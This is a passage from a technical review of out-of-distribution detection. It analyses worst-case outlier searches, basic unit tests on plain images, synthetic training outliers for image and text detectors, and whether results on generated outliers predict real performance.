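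The acceptance rule in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, probably by mistake, and would steer the search towards high scores. The appendix's version of the search also keeps the last image instead of the lowest-scoring one. The description here follows the main text.

The search needs only a detector's scores, so it works on any detector, but each test takes about 10 million of them. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues measured, computing them takes about half an hour for an MSP detector and three days for CSI, the slowest, not counting the time to generate the images.

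### Near-equal detectors separate

The table gives AUROC on ordinary SVHN images and on the outliers each search found. "Small noise" is a separate attack, included for comparison, that changes each pixel value by at most 0.01.

| Detector | SVHN | Small noise | Affine | Colour | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 |
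| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |

CSI combines several scores in a feature space learned without labels. ROWL and ATOM are classifiers trained on outliers that an attacker has altered. The top five detectors score within 0.005 of each other on ordinary SVHN images, but the best and worst of them differ by 0.724 on GAN outliers.

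A detector's resistance to one family of outliers is a poor guide to its resistance to another. CSI is vulnerable to small noise that barely affects ATOM, but ATOM does much worse than CSI on GAN outliers. CSI probably does well on affine and colour changes because its training uses similar ones, so those two columns partly measure how well it handles the kinds of changes it was trained on.

The Mahalanobis detector also had an advantage, because Yoon and colleagues set its layer weights using 1,000 SVHN images. That tuning may help explain the 0.993, but the detector could still fail on new images of the same kind. The search also showed that the detector accepts pink and cyan images with high confidence.

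### The lowest rank

Yoon and colleagues also report MinRank, the number of ID test images, out of 10,000, that score lower than the lowest-scoring outlier. A perfect detector gets 10,000. MinRank divided by 10,000 is the worst case in the formula above among the outliers the search found.

A threshold strict enough to reject every outlier found can accept no more ID images than the detector's MinRank. For the GAN family, CSI's MinRank is 6,866, so it would have to reject at least 31% of ID images. Outlier exposure, with a MinRank of 1,774, would have to reject at least 82%, and the Mahalanobis detector, with a MinRank of 2, would have to reject almost all of them.

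Even without a search, MinRank can reveal failures that don't show up in AUROC. On ordinary SVHN images, the Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.993 but a MinRank of 69, meaning it scored at least one real house number as more like CIFAR-10 than 99% of CIFAR-10 images.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On GAN outliers made from SVHN, ROWL has a much better AUROC than ACET (0.659 against 0.425) but a much worse MinRank (260 against 1,304). On GAN images of faces, CSI's AUROC of 0.484 is only seventh among the 11 stronger detectors, but its MinRank of 3,225 is the best. The searches typically found fairly bad failures in CSI, but no disastrous ones.

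MinRank depends on a single image, so it is unstable. ROWL's MinRank of 260 has a standard error of 179 over five runs. Running more searches can only lower MinRank, so MinRanks are comparable only when the amount of searching is the same.

### Reading an AUROC on chosen outliers

Outlier exposure's AUROC of 0.62 on the GAN outliers is the average percentile of 5,000 images, each chosen as the lowest-scoring of about 2,000 candidates. Typical GAN images would get a higher AUROC, possibly much higher.

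Keeping only the lowest score has a large effect even without a clever search. Suppose ID scores follow $N(0,1)$ and outlier scores follow $N(4,1)$. A tester builds a test set by repeatedly drawing $n$ outliers at random and keeping the one with the lowest score.

| Outliers drawn for each one kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 |

Every row uses the same detector and family. The steps of a real search resemble one another, so it covers less variety than 2,000 independent draws, but it is also designed to move towards low scores. An excellent detector could therefore score an AUROC of 0.70 on such a test.

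Part of the fall from 0.997 to 0.620 for outlier exposure may come from the generator rather than the search, since the detector could do worse on StyleGAN2 images than on photographs even when the images are drawn at random. The AUROC on randomly drawn GAN images would separate the two effects, but Yoon and colleagues' main results do not include it.

Each detector is also tested on a different set of outliers, chosen to defeat it. CSI's 0.893 and outlier exposure's 0.620 therefore reflect how well a fixed amount of searching worked against each detector, which depends partly on how easy its scores are to search. Applying an increasing function to a detector's scores, such as cubing them, leaves every ordinary AUROC unchanged, but it changes the size of the search's uphill steps and so can change which outliers the search finds.

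An outlier that the search finds is a real failure of the detector, whatever the search method. But a high AUROC may mean either that the detector has few failures or only that this search missed them.

A fairer comparison tests every detector on the outliers found against each of the others, as Yoon and colleagues did. Images chosen to fool other detectors also fooled the normalized autoencoder (NAE) and the Mahalanobis detector. Images that fooled one detector were most likely to fool others built on similar ideas, such as those that use a classifier's confidence. Outlier exposure and CSI work quite differently, and each detected the other's worst cases, so combining them might remove many of these failures.

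### Whether the worst case is still an outlier

The worst case is informative only if it is an outlier. This is easy to defend for the SVHN families under the object definition, because a rotated or pink house number is still a house number, not an animal or a vehicle.

In the GAN family, Yoon and colleagues found that some codes produce something like noise instead of a house number. This did not happen when they drew images from the generator in the usual way, so the search had reached codes that random sampling practically never hits. They could not prevent this, but they kept the images because noise is clearly not in-distribution. Keeping them is reasonable if the test is meant to find any failure at all. But a detector's result on noise is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar house numbers, and a single noise image could determine the MinRank.

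When outliers are close to the ID data, ID contamination is a much bigger danger in a search than in an average. If one image in 1,000 from a generator is really ID, the contamination lowers a perfect detector's AUROC by 0.0005 in an ordinary test. But 2,000 random draws have an 86% chance of including at least one such image. A good detector correctly gives it a low score, and the search then keeps it as the worst "outlier". A better detector is therefore more likely to have an ID image as its worst case.

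The low-scoring images are therefore the ones to inspect. Checking a random sample from the generator is enough to estimate contamination when the test reports an average, but it would probably miss the few images that determine the result when the test looks for failures.

### Seventeen basic checks

The other alternative to an average is the set of unit tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which needs no search. The tests, named after the small checks that programmers run on software, use 17 kinds of simple image that any good detector should reject. There are 400 images of each kind, in the sizes and file formats of ImageNet photographs.

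| Group | Unit tests |
|---|---|
| Plain | Black; white; a shade of grey; any single colour |
| Stripes | Three random colours; three colours with each channel fully on or off; 4 to 20 horizontal stripes; 4 to 20 vertical stripes |
| Pixel noise | Uniform; Gaussian; each colour value 0 or 1 at random; the shuffled pixels of an ImageNet photograph |
| Blurred noise | Two versions stretched to full contrast; one close to a single colour; blurred shuffled pixels; coloured blobs |

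A detector fails a test if its FPR95 on the test's images is above 10%, though the user can choose a different limit. The result is the number of failed tests, which should be zero.

Bitterwolf and colleagues count failures because an average would hide them. If a detector accepted every black image, adding black images to NINCO as a 65th class would raise the detector's mean FPR95 by at most 1.5 percentage points. The tests also don't represent any realistic mixture of inputs, so their average would have no clear meaning.

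The plain tests correspond to familiar camera faults. A covered lens or a dead sensor gives a black image, and overexposure gives a white one. A camera that fails at noon may send the same black frame for the rest of the day, and a detector that accepts one of these frames accepts them all. The 400 black images differ only in size and format, so once resized for the network they are effectively one input, and the FPR is either 0 or 100%.

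### Strong detectors that accept a black image

ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several of the tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. ViM adds a logit that grows with the part of the feature vector lying outside the main directions of the in-distribution features. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts from the Mahalanobis distance the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

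These methods are among the best on natural outliers. For three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the table shows the share of plain images accepted, the number of failed tests and the mean FPR95 on NINCO. BiT is a large convolutional network with an older design than ConvNeXt.

| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey | Failed tests | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 51.9% |
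| ViT-B, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 2 | 32.6% |
| ViT-B, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 27.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 37.4% |
| BiT, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11 | 67.8% |
| BiT, ViM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 40.7% |

On ConvNeXt-T, ViM is the best of the 11 methods against natural outliers, but it accepts every black, white and grey image as in-distribution. Someone who chose it by its NINCO score would have a detector that accepts the black image from a camera with its lens cap on. The pattern reverses on BiT, where ViM passes every test and MSP fails 11. The results depend on the combination of network and method, so a method that passes on one network may fail on another.

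The number of failed tests is also a crude summary, so readers need the individual rates as well. MSP on ConvNeXt-T fails three tests and ViM fails four, but MSP never accepts more than 16% of the images in any test. Chance also affects which detectors fail near the 10% limit. A detector that accepts 9% of some kind of noise in the long run would exceed the limit on about one in five samples of 400 images.

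A line or two of code that measures how much the pixels vary would catch all four plain tests without a neural network, and it would be sensible to install such a check. A detector's failures on these tests are still useful, because accepting a black image shows that the detector is measuring something other than what its designers intended.

### A cause and a repair

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces the problem to the length of the feature vectors. An image with little variation produces weak activations, so its feature vector is short. In many networks, the lengths of ID feature vectors vary widely, both between classes and within them. The Mahalanobis detector therefore gives little weight to differences in length, and an unusually short vector raises the outlier score only slightly.

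A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose that the features of one class average (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A black image has features (0, 1). Its Mahalanobis score is

$$\left(\frac{10}{5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1}{1}\right)^2 = 5$$

The threshold that accepts 95% of a two-dimensional Gaussian is 5.99, so the detector accepts the black image. Dividing every vector by its length moves most in-distribution vectors to within about 0.2 of (1, 0), while the black image stays at (0, 1), far outside the class.

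Müller and Hein's repair is exactly this division, applied before fitting the class means and the covariance. They reran the 17 unit tests on three networks:

| Network | Failed before | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5 | 0 |
| SwinV2 | 10 | 0 |
| ViT with CLIP pretraining | 14 | 0 |

The repair also helped with photographs, lowering average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% over 44 networks and five sets of natural outliers. On NINCO, one SwinV2 network's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Detectors had been missing natural outliers with short feature vectors for the same reason they missed the black images, but in an average over photographs, these failures looked like ordinary difficulty.

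Three of the 44 networks did not benefit. Two of these were Vision Transformers trained with the recipe behind Bitterwolf and colleagues' best NINCO results, and the feature lengths of both networks were already well behaved. This explains why the Mahalanobis detector performed so well on those networks and so erratically on others.

Equalising the lengths doesn't guarantee a pass, though. The nearest-neighbour detector already equalises them, but it failed 14 of the 17 tests in the study by Bitterwolf and colleagues when used with a DeiT3 transformer without extra pretraining.

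### More checks, on a sorting machine

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) extended the list to 25 kinds of synthetic image, with 500 of each, to imitate camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors. Their ID data are photographs of food, such as almonds or varieties of wheat, from an industrial sorting machine, always on the same blue background. They tested 22 detectors and also measured FPR99, the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of ID inputs, because a threshold that accepts only 95% would throw away 5% of good food, which a factory can rarely afford.

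The table gives averages over four classification tasks and two types of network. The "other foods" outliers are near the training data in category. GRAM compares correlations between activations in the network's intermediate layers.

| Detector | Synthetic, FPR95 | Synthetic, FPR99 | Other foods, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.4% | 2.4% | 35.7% |
| ViM | 14.1% | 23.9% | 45.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.3% | 35.1% | 43.8% |
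| Mahalanobis | 23.7% | 32.5% | 48.2% |
| Energy | 53.8% | 68.9% | 59.8% |
| MSP | 62.4% | 79.7% | 68.8% |

Most of the 22 detectors accepted over 30% of the synthetic images at the stricter threshold. The energy detector had a lower AUROC on these supposedly easy images (0.693) than on other foods (0.776), another case in which remote inputs get confident predictions.

ViM does far better than MSP here, but on many ImageNet networks MSP handled plain images and ViM did not. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform photographs of single objects produce a more orderly feature space, which suits detectors that measure distances in it. If so, a detector's basic checks need to be repeated whenever the ID data change.

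However, the figures for synthetic images are averages, so they have the weakness that counting failures was meant to avoid. A factory with a faulty camera would need to know whether ViM's 14.1% means that it accepts about 14% of every kind of image, or that it accepts every image of three or four of the 25 kinds and none of the others.

One test on the longer list swaps the colour channels of an image. Krumpl and colleagues found that the resulting images lie close to the ID data in feature space. A recoloured image of a wheat grain is still ID if ID is defined by the object shown, but a test for camera faults should count it as an outlier.

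GRAM almost never fails on the synthetic images, but in the almond task it accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

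## Training and tuning detectors on generated outliers

One way to fix a detector that accepts rye flakes as almonds is to train it on pictures of rye flakes. But nobody can photograph everything that might land on a sorting machine, so this is worthwhile only if it also helps the detector reject other outliers. How much it helps depends on where the training outliers lie, and researchers disagree about the best place for them.

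### Outlier exposure

The standard method, outlier exposure, comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It fine-tunes a trained classifier with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ is a weight (0.5 for images and 1 for text). The first term rewards correct labels on ID inputs. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class equal probability on an auxiliary outlier. Apart from a constant, the second term is the penalty that Lee and colleagues applied to their boundary GAN's samples.

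Hendrycks and colleagues used real pictures instead. For CIFAR, they took a huge collection of small web photographs and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. The average AUROC of MSP rose from 0.893 to 0.978 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and from 0.731 to 0.879 with CIFAR-100. (Their FPR95 is a different quantity from the one used here. They treat outliers as the positive class, so it is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers.)

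They also tried making outliers by adding noise to images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. A network only has to learn what separates the auxiliary outliers from the ID data, and that may be a trait no other outlier shares.

### One nearby outlier and one distant outlier

Suppose the ID data fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and training puts the detector's boundary halfway between the disc and a single auxiliary outlier. A distant outlier at (9, 0) puts the boundary 5 units from the origin, and a nearby one at (2, 0) puts it 1.5 units away. The table shows which test outliers the detector catches when its boundary is a vertical line and when it is a circle.

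| Test outlier | Line at 5 | Line at 1.5 | Circle, radius 5 | Circle, radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| (0, 3) | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| (−9, 0) | missed | missed | caught | caught |

The nearby outlier does at least as well in every row, but it leaves less room for error. A new ID input at a distance of 1.6 would now cause a false alarm. If the generator mistakenly places the outlier inside the disc, at (0.8, 0), no boundary can reject it without also rejecting ID inputs.

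The direction in which the outliers lie from the data also matters, unless the detector happens to learn a circular boundary. The boundaries real networks learn are neither lines nor circles, and Vernekar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on outliers around the edge of the data could still be confident about points far beyond those outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) calls this kind of low-dimensional picture "deceptively reasonable" for deep detectors. It also found random web photographs fairly uninformative as auxiliary outliers for a collection of manufactured products, where the anomalies can be subtle.

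### SynOOD: staying near the boundary

SynOOD, the method in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, makes auxiliary outliers that still resemble an ID photograph:

1. A vision-language model lists what the photograph contains besides its subject. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing.
2. An inpainting model partly redraws the photograph, with the list as its prompt.
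3. A ResNet-50 computes the energy of the result, and the method adjusts the starting noise to make the next version more of an outlier. It does this three times.
4. The finished images then serve to fine-tune CLIP, which compares each image with ID class names and with "negative labels", the names of other things.

(The printed loss for step 3 has the opposite sign and would make the images look more like ID data to the ResNet-50, probably because of a misprint.)

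With ImageNet-1k as the ID data, SynOOD raised average AUROC by 2.80 percentage points, from 0.942 to 0.970, and cut FPR95 by 11.13 points. The comparison is with NegLabel, which uses negative labels without the fine-tuning. Against the strongest rivals in the same study, the lead is less than 0.004 in AUROC and about 3 points in FPR95. Nearly all of the gain over NegLabel comes from two of the four test sets:

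| Outliers | NegLabel, FPR95 | SynOOD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| SUN (scenes) | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Places (scenes) | 35.6% | 12.1% |
| Textures | 43.6% | 22.9% |

The improvement on Places is suspicious, because 59.5% of the Places images in Bitterwolf and colleagues' audit contained ID objects. If the share is the same here, a detector that accepts only 12.1% of the set must reject at least about four-fifths of the images with ID objects. SynOOD trains CLIP to reject scenes made of ordinary background, so it may well have learned to reject these images too.

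FPR95 fell only from 74.7% to 71.7% on outliers close in meaning to ImageNet, where nearby training outliers should help most, but from 25.7% to 17.1% on more distant ones. Several older detectors also had a higher AUROC than SynOOD's 0.776 on the close outliers, although they used networks trained on all of ImageNet, while SynOOD fine-tuned on only 50,000 ID images.

The best evidence for placing outliers near the ID data is a comparison that changed only the images used for fine-tuning. FPR95 was 14.3% when the images were generated from ID photographs and negative labels, and 21.9% when they were generated from the negative labels alone.

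### ARES: moving away from it

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, argue that outliers made near the ID data have too little in common with real outliers. Their method has four stages:

1. **Escape.** Blend each ID image with pictures of fractals, but keep its class label.
2. **Expansion.** Mix the features of pairs of these blended images.
3. **Estimation.** Fit one Gaussian to all the mixed features, and take outliers from its least likely region.
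4. **Divergence.** Train the network to push apart the energies of the blended images and the outliers.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, average FPR95 was 8.6%, compared with 32.3% for VOS, which samples the tails of each class. With CIFAR-100, it was 38.1%, compared with 71.6% for VOS.

These results don't isolate the effect of distance. The blended images count as ID during training, so the network also learns to classify a cat image blended with a fractal as a cat, and this kind of data augmentation can improve detection by itself. Removing the escape stage raised FPR95 the most, from 6.0% to 11.3%, but it removes both the augmentation and the distance. Jung and colleagues ran this test on only one outlier dataset. Their evidence that the outliers are far away is a two-dimensional projection of the features, which can distort distances.

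ARES also trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data), while most of the methods it was compared with trained for 100. With 100 epochs, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 13.5%, still better than VOS but worse than the 9.0% that the same paper reports for DreamOOD.

### Can the results be compared?

SynOOD fine-tunes CLIP for ImageNet, while ARES trains a small network on CIFAR, so the two cannot be compared directly. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison because it also places outliers near a boundary but uses CIFAR-100. It counts how many small steps are needed to change the predicted class of each ID feature vector, chooses the vectors that need the fewest, and pushes them slightly past the boundary. A diffusion model then turns the results into images.

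On outliers from the same five sources, BOOD's average FPR95 is 10.7%, compared with 38.1% for ARES. The two papers' results for VOS and DreamOOD are within 3 points of each other, but their results for the Mahalanobis detector differ by 15, so their set-ups are not identical. The set-up alone probably doesn't explain the 27-point gap between BOOD and ARES. But BOOD also uses a diffusion model trained on a vast number of other images, while ARES adds only fractals. On ImageNet-100, BOOD's advantage over DreamOOD was just 3.4 points.

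"Boundary" refers to something different in each method. BOOD crosses the boundary between two ID classes, so a cat image pushed across it might become an ordinary dog image, which would still be ID. SynOOD stays close to one photograph, and ARES tries to leave the region that contains all the classes. A fair test would keep the network, loss and number of outliers fixed and vary only a measured distance.

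### Features or pixels

*Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2023) varied the space in which the synthetic data were made and kept the network, loss and training settings fixed. The detectors were trained on ten medical image datasets. The feature-space outliers came from the tails of each class, as in VOS. The pixel-space outliers were training images that had been badly damaged, for example by cutting them into 16 patches and shuffling the patches.

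They also generated inliers, which the detector should learn to accept. Pixel-space inliers were mildly altered images. Feature-space inliers came from the tails of each class, although VOS trains a detector to reject vectors of this kind. The table shows their AUROCs averaged over the ten datasets.

| Synthetic inliers | Synthetic outliers | Other kinds of image | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
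| None | Features (VOS) | 0.676 | 0.580 |
| None | Pixels | 0.898 | 0.599 |
| Pixels | Features | 0.728 | 0.620 |
| Pixels | Pixels | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Features | Pixels | 0.985 | 0.865 |

Without synthetic inliers, moving the outliers from feature space to pixel space raised AUROC by 0.22 on other kinds of image, such as skin photographs given to a model trained on blood cells, but by only 0.02 on new classes, such as an unseen disease. Moving the inliers into feature space raised AUROC on new classes by 0.16. A detector trained to accept rare members of known classes can be stricter about everything else.

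The choice of space clearly mattered in these experiments, but shuffled patches are also more varied than tail samples and look much less like the ID data. Narayanaswamy and colleagues credit the diversity of the pixel-space outliers for the results on other kinds of image. Their study therefore doesn't establish that space matters more than distance.

Feature-space outliers have a more basic limitation in object detection. VOS trains a detector to score the objects it finds, but not to find unfamiliar ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained VOS on street scenes and tested it on 557 real obstacles. It found 16, while a detector trained without auxiliary outliers found 142 and one trained on outliers painted into the photographs found 474.

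### Outliers written by a language model

For text, a language model can write the auxiliary outliers. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. To generate near outliers, which come from the same domain as the ID data but belong to other classes, they included ID examples in the prompt. For far outliers, they had the model write a few examples of a different kind of text and then imitate them. They removed invalid and repetitive texts and those of unsuitable length, then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model to classify inputs as acceptable, unacceptable or OOD.

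They tested this on toxicity detection, where the ID data are online comments, and on finding misaligned outputs, where the ID data are a language model's answers about non-violent unethical behaviour. The table gives FPR95. The third column shows the score of the best of four detectors that used no outliers in training.

| ID data | Test outliers | No outliers | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
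| Comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Comments | Machine-written hate speech | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Answers | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Answers | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Answers | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The comparison with real outliers is more informative than the comparison with detectors that had none. Synthetic outliers were as good as real ones for maths problems but clearly worse for near outliers. They could also interfere with the main task. When the outliers were sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on in-distribution answers fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. A separate detector avoids this loss because it leaves the original classifier unchanged.

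The third application was a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. This model was reliable on chat but poor on reasoning. A small added layer recognises reasoning tasks so that a developer can ignore the scores there. The layer was right 94.8% of the time when trained on synthetic outliers and 95.2% when trained on real ones.

These results depend partly on knowing which outliers to expect. Abbas and colleagues generated outliers to match each test set, such as invented maths problems for a test on maths problems. In a separate experiment, training the toxicity detector on nearby outliers did not automatically teach it to reject distant ones. When they trained it only on synthetic hate speech, its FPR95 on maths problems was 41 points higher than with real hate speech. Adding synthetic maths problems reduced that gap to 0.1 points.

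### Tuning on artificial outliers

Steinbuss and Böhm used artificial outliers to tune a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ID data. They tried 27 combinations of its two settings and kept the one with the lowest average of the error rates on ID data and on artificial outliers. They also trained ordinary two-class support vector machines on the same outliers. The two methods performed almost equally well on 16 datasets, with average correlations of 0.29 to 0.31 between predicted and true labels.

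The choice of generator mattered far more. The table gives the same correlation, first when a generator supplied the outliers for training or tuning, then when it supplied the test outliers.

| Generator | For training or tuning | For testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each attribute | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Uniform box | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian tails | 0.11 | 0.68 |

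Outliers that are easy to detect make poor training material, so the rankings of generators by ease of detection and by usefulness for training are roughly opposite. Outliers that are very hard to detect can be just as bad for training. The generator surReg produced the hardest outliers to detect, at 0.05, but scored only 0.11 for training, possibly because its outliers lie too close to the ID data. Karzanov and Detyniecki aim for outliers between these extremes for the same reason.

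Tuning can also determine which detector scores higher on a test. Suppose a detector combines two scores, $a$ and $b$, that are independent and follow $N(0,1)$ on ID inputs. Far outliers raise the average of $a$ by 3, and near outliers raise the average of $b$ by 2. The detector's score is $a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta$, and tuning sets $\theta$. A second detector weights the two scores equally and has no settings to tune.

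| Detector | AUROC, far outliers | AUROC, near outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on far outliers | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Tuned on near outliers | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Equal weights, no tuning | 0.93 | 0.84 |

When the adjustable detector is tuned on outliers with one placement and tested on outliers with the other, it does no better than guessing, and its rival scores much higher. Anyone who tunes and tests on the same placement will miss this and conclude that the adjustable detector is better.

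### Holding out known classes

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tune detectors without collecting or generating outliers. They choose some ID classes at random, train a copy of the network without them, and treat the missing classes as outliers for that copy. They repeat this with other random choices, then apply the detector settings with the best average AUROC to the original network.

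They compared this with tuning on images of Gaussian noise and on ID images with small adversarial changes. The detectors ReAct, ASH, VRA and PLF reshape a network's activations before scoring them. The table shows AUROC averaged over six outlier datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

| Detector | Settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
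| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.807 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.808 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.809 |

PLF ranks last when tuned on noise and second when tuned on held-out classes. It has seven settings that can adapt to the wrong outliers. Nearest neighbours has only one setting, its results barely change, and it is the best detector in every column.

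Held-out classes are a kind of placement too, and they favour tests on new classes. On ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, PLF tuned on held-out classes had an AUROC of 0.738 on SSB-hard, whose images resemble ImageNet, compared with 0.645 when tuned on noise. On Textures, noise was the better choice, at 0.954 against 0.903. (Mondal and colleagues write that held-out classes were best for PLF on all five outlier sets here, but their results show three.)

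The method takes a fair amount of compute, since CIFAR-10 alone required 50 extra networks. It also can't prepare a detector for inputs unlike the ID classes, such as images from a broken camera.

### When training and test outliers overlap

In outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues required auxiliary and test outliers to be separate. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) wrongly describes the method as allowing some overlap, but its own rule is stricter. Detectors train on far outliers when the test uses near ones, and vice versa. This prevents leakage between the two sets, but the training outliers are never at the same distance as the test outliers, so the results may understate how much well-placed training outliers can help.

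A generator makes overlap harder to notice, because it can produce a test class without copying any test images. Ilyas and colleagues used ChatGPT to list 90 classes of objects to paint into street photographs, and 20 of those classes also occur in the test sets. To measure the effect of this overlap, they removed those 20 and retrained, then did the same with 20 classes that appear in none of the test sets, such as vacuum cleaners and printers. The table gives average precision, which rises from 0 to 100 as a detector finds and outlines objects more accurately.

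| Detector | Test set | All 90 classes | Without the 20 shared | Without 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | RoadObstacle | 48.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| DINO-DETR | RoadAnomaly | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| DINO-DETR | LostAndFound | 32.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO | RoadAnomaly | 29.3 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Grounding DINO | LostAndFound | 29.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

If the detectors' results depended mainly on the shared classes, removing those classes should have hurt performance much more than removing the unrelated ones. For DINO-DETR, the difference was at most 1.1 points. For Grounding DINO, removing the unrelated classes hurt slightly more. These numbers fit Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion that variety matters more than overlap.

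The experiment cannot show how the detectors handle objects absent from their training data, though, because both were pretrained on large collections of labelled photographs. DINO-DETR, for example, was pretrained on COCO, which includes sheep, and a flock of sheep is one of the anomalies in RoadAnomaly.

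## Whether results on synthetic outliers predict real performance

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on synthetic outliers, and its developers conclude that it will do about as well in use. Their conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The samples are outliers.
2. The detector reacts to what the samples show, and not to traces of the generator.
3. The placement of the samples resembles that of the outliers the detector will meet.
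4. Nobody chose the samples by a measure that the detector also uses.

The developers may expect the AUROC to stay near 0.90 on real outliers, or only expect the detector to keep its rank among other detectors. The evidence is much stronger for ranks than for AUROC values. Showing that a detector can fail requires less evidence than either prediction, because one clear outlier that the detector accepts as ID is enough. A failure found by a worst-case search therefore depends only on the first premise.

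### Whether the samples are outliers

ID contamination limits even a perfect detector's score and can reverse a ranking, but people can check for it by looking at the images, and software can do part of the checking. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) paint objects into street photographs. They then use a segmentation model to search the painted region for the object, and discard the image if the model finds nothing.

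This check catches objects that failed to appear, but not mistakes in the list of objects. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, painted 42 kinds of object, from armchairs to zebras, into photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. One of the 42 is "baby", and Cityscapes has a class for people. A model that detected the baby would confirm the image as an outlier, although it arguably shows an ID object. If all 42 kinds are equally common, babies make up 2.4% of the objects, which would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by only about 0.01.

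### Traces of the generator

Image generators leave consistent traces in their output, such as unusual textures, and a detector may react to these instead of the object. The traces also differ between generators. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tested programs trained to recognise art from two image generators, and all of them did substantially worse on art from a third. Evidence that one generator's traces are harmless therefore may not apply to another's.

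The natural control is to generate in-distribution (ID) images with the same model and settings as the outliers and check whether the detector flags them too. Suppose ID scores follow $N(0,1)$, the generator's traces add 1 to the score, and unfamiliar content adds 0.5.

| Comparison | What differs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Generated outliers and real ID images | Traces and content | 0.86 |
| Generated ID images and real ID images | Traces | 0.76 |
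| Generated outliers and generated ID images | Content | 0.64 |

A test without the control would give 0.86 for a detector that barely recognises new content. Traces can also lower the score, for example if the generator produces smoother images. A drop of 0.5 would cancel the effect of the content, and the detector would appear to do no better than chance.

Loiseau and colleagues ran this control on 40 networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They painted cars, an ID class, into Cityscapes photographs. The networks responded to the synthetic cars much as they did to real ones, and very differently than to synthetic outliers. This is good evidence that traces did not drive those results. But cars are one very common class, and the detector scores came from the networks' logits. A detector that measures reconstruction error might be more sensitive to traces.

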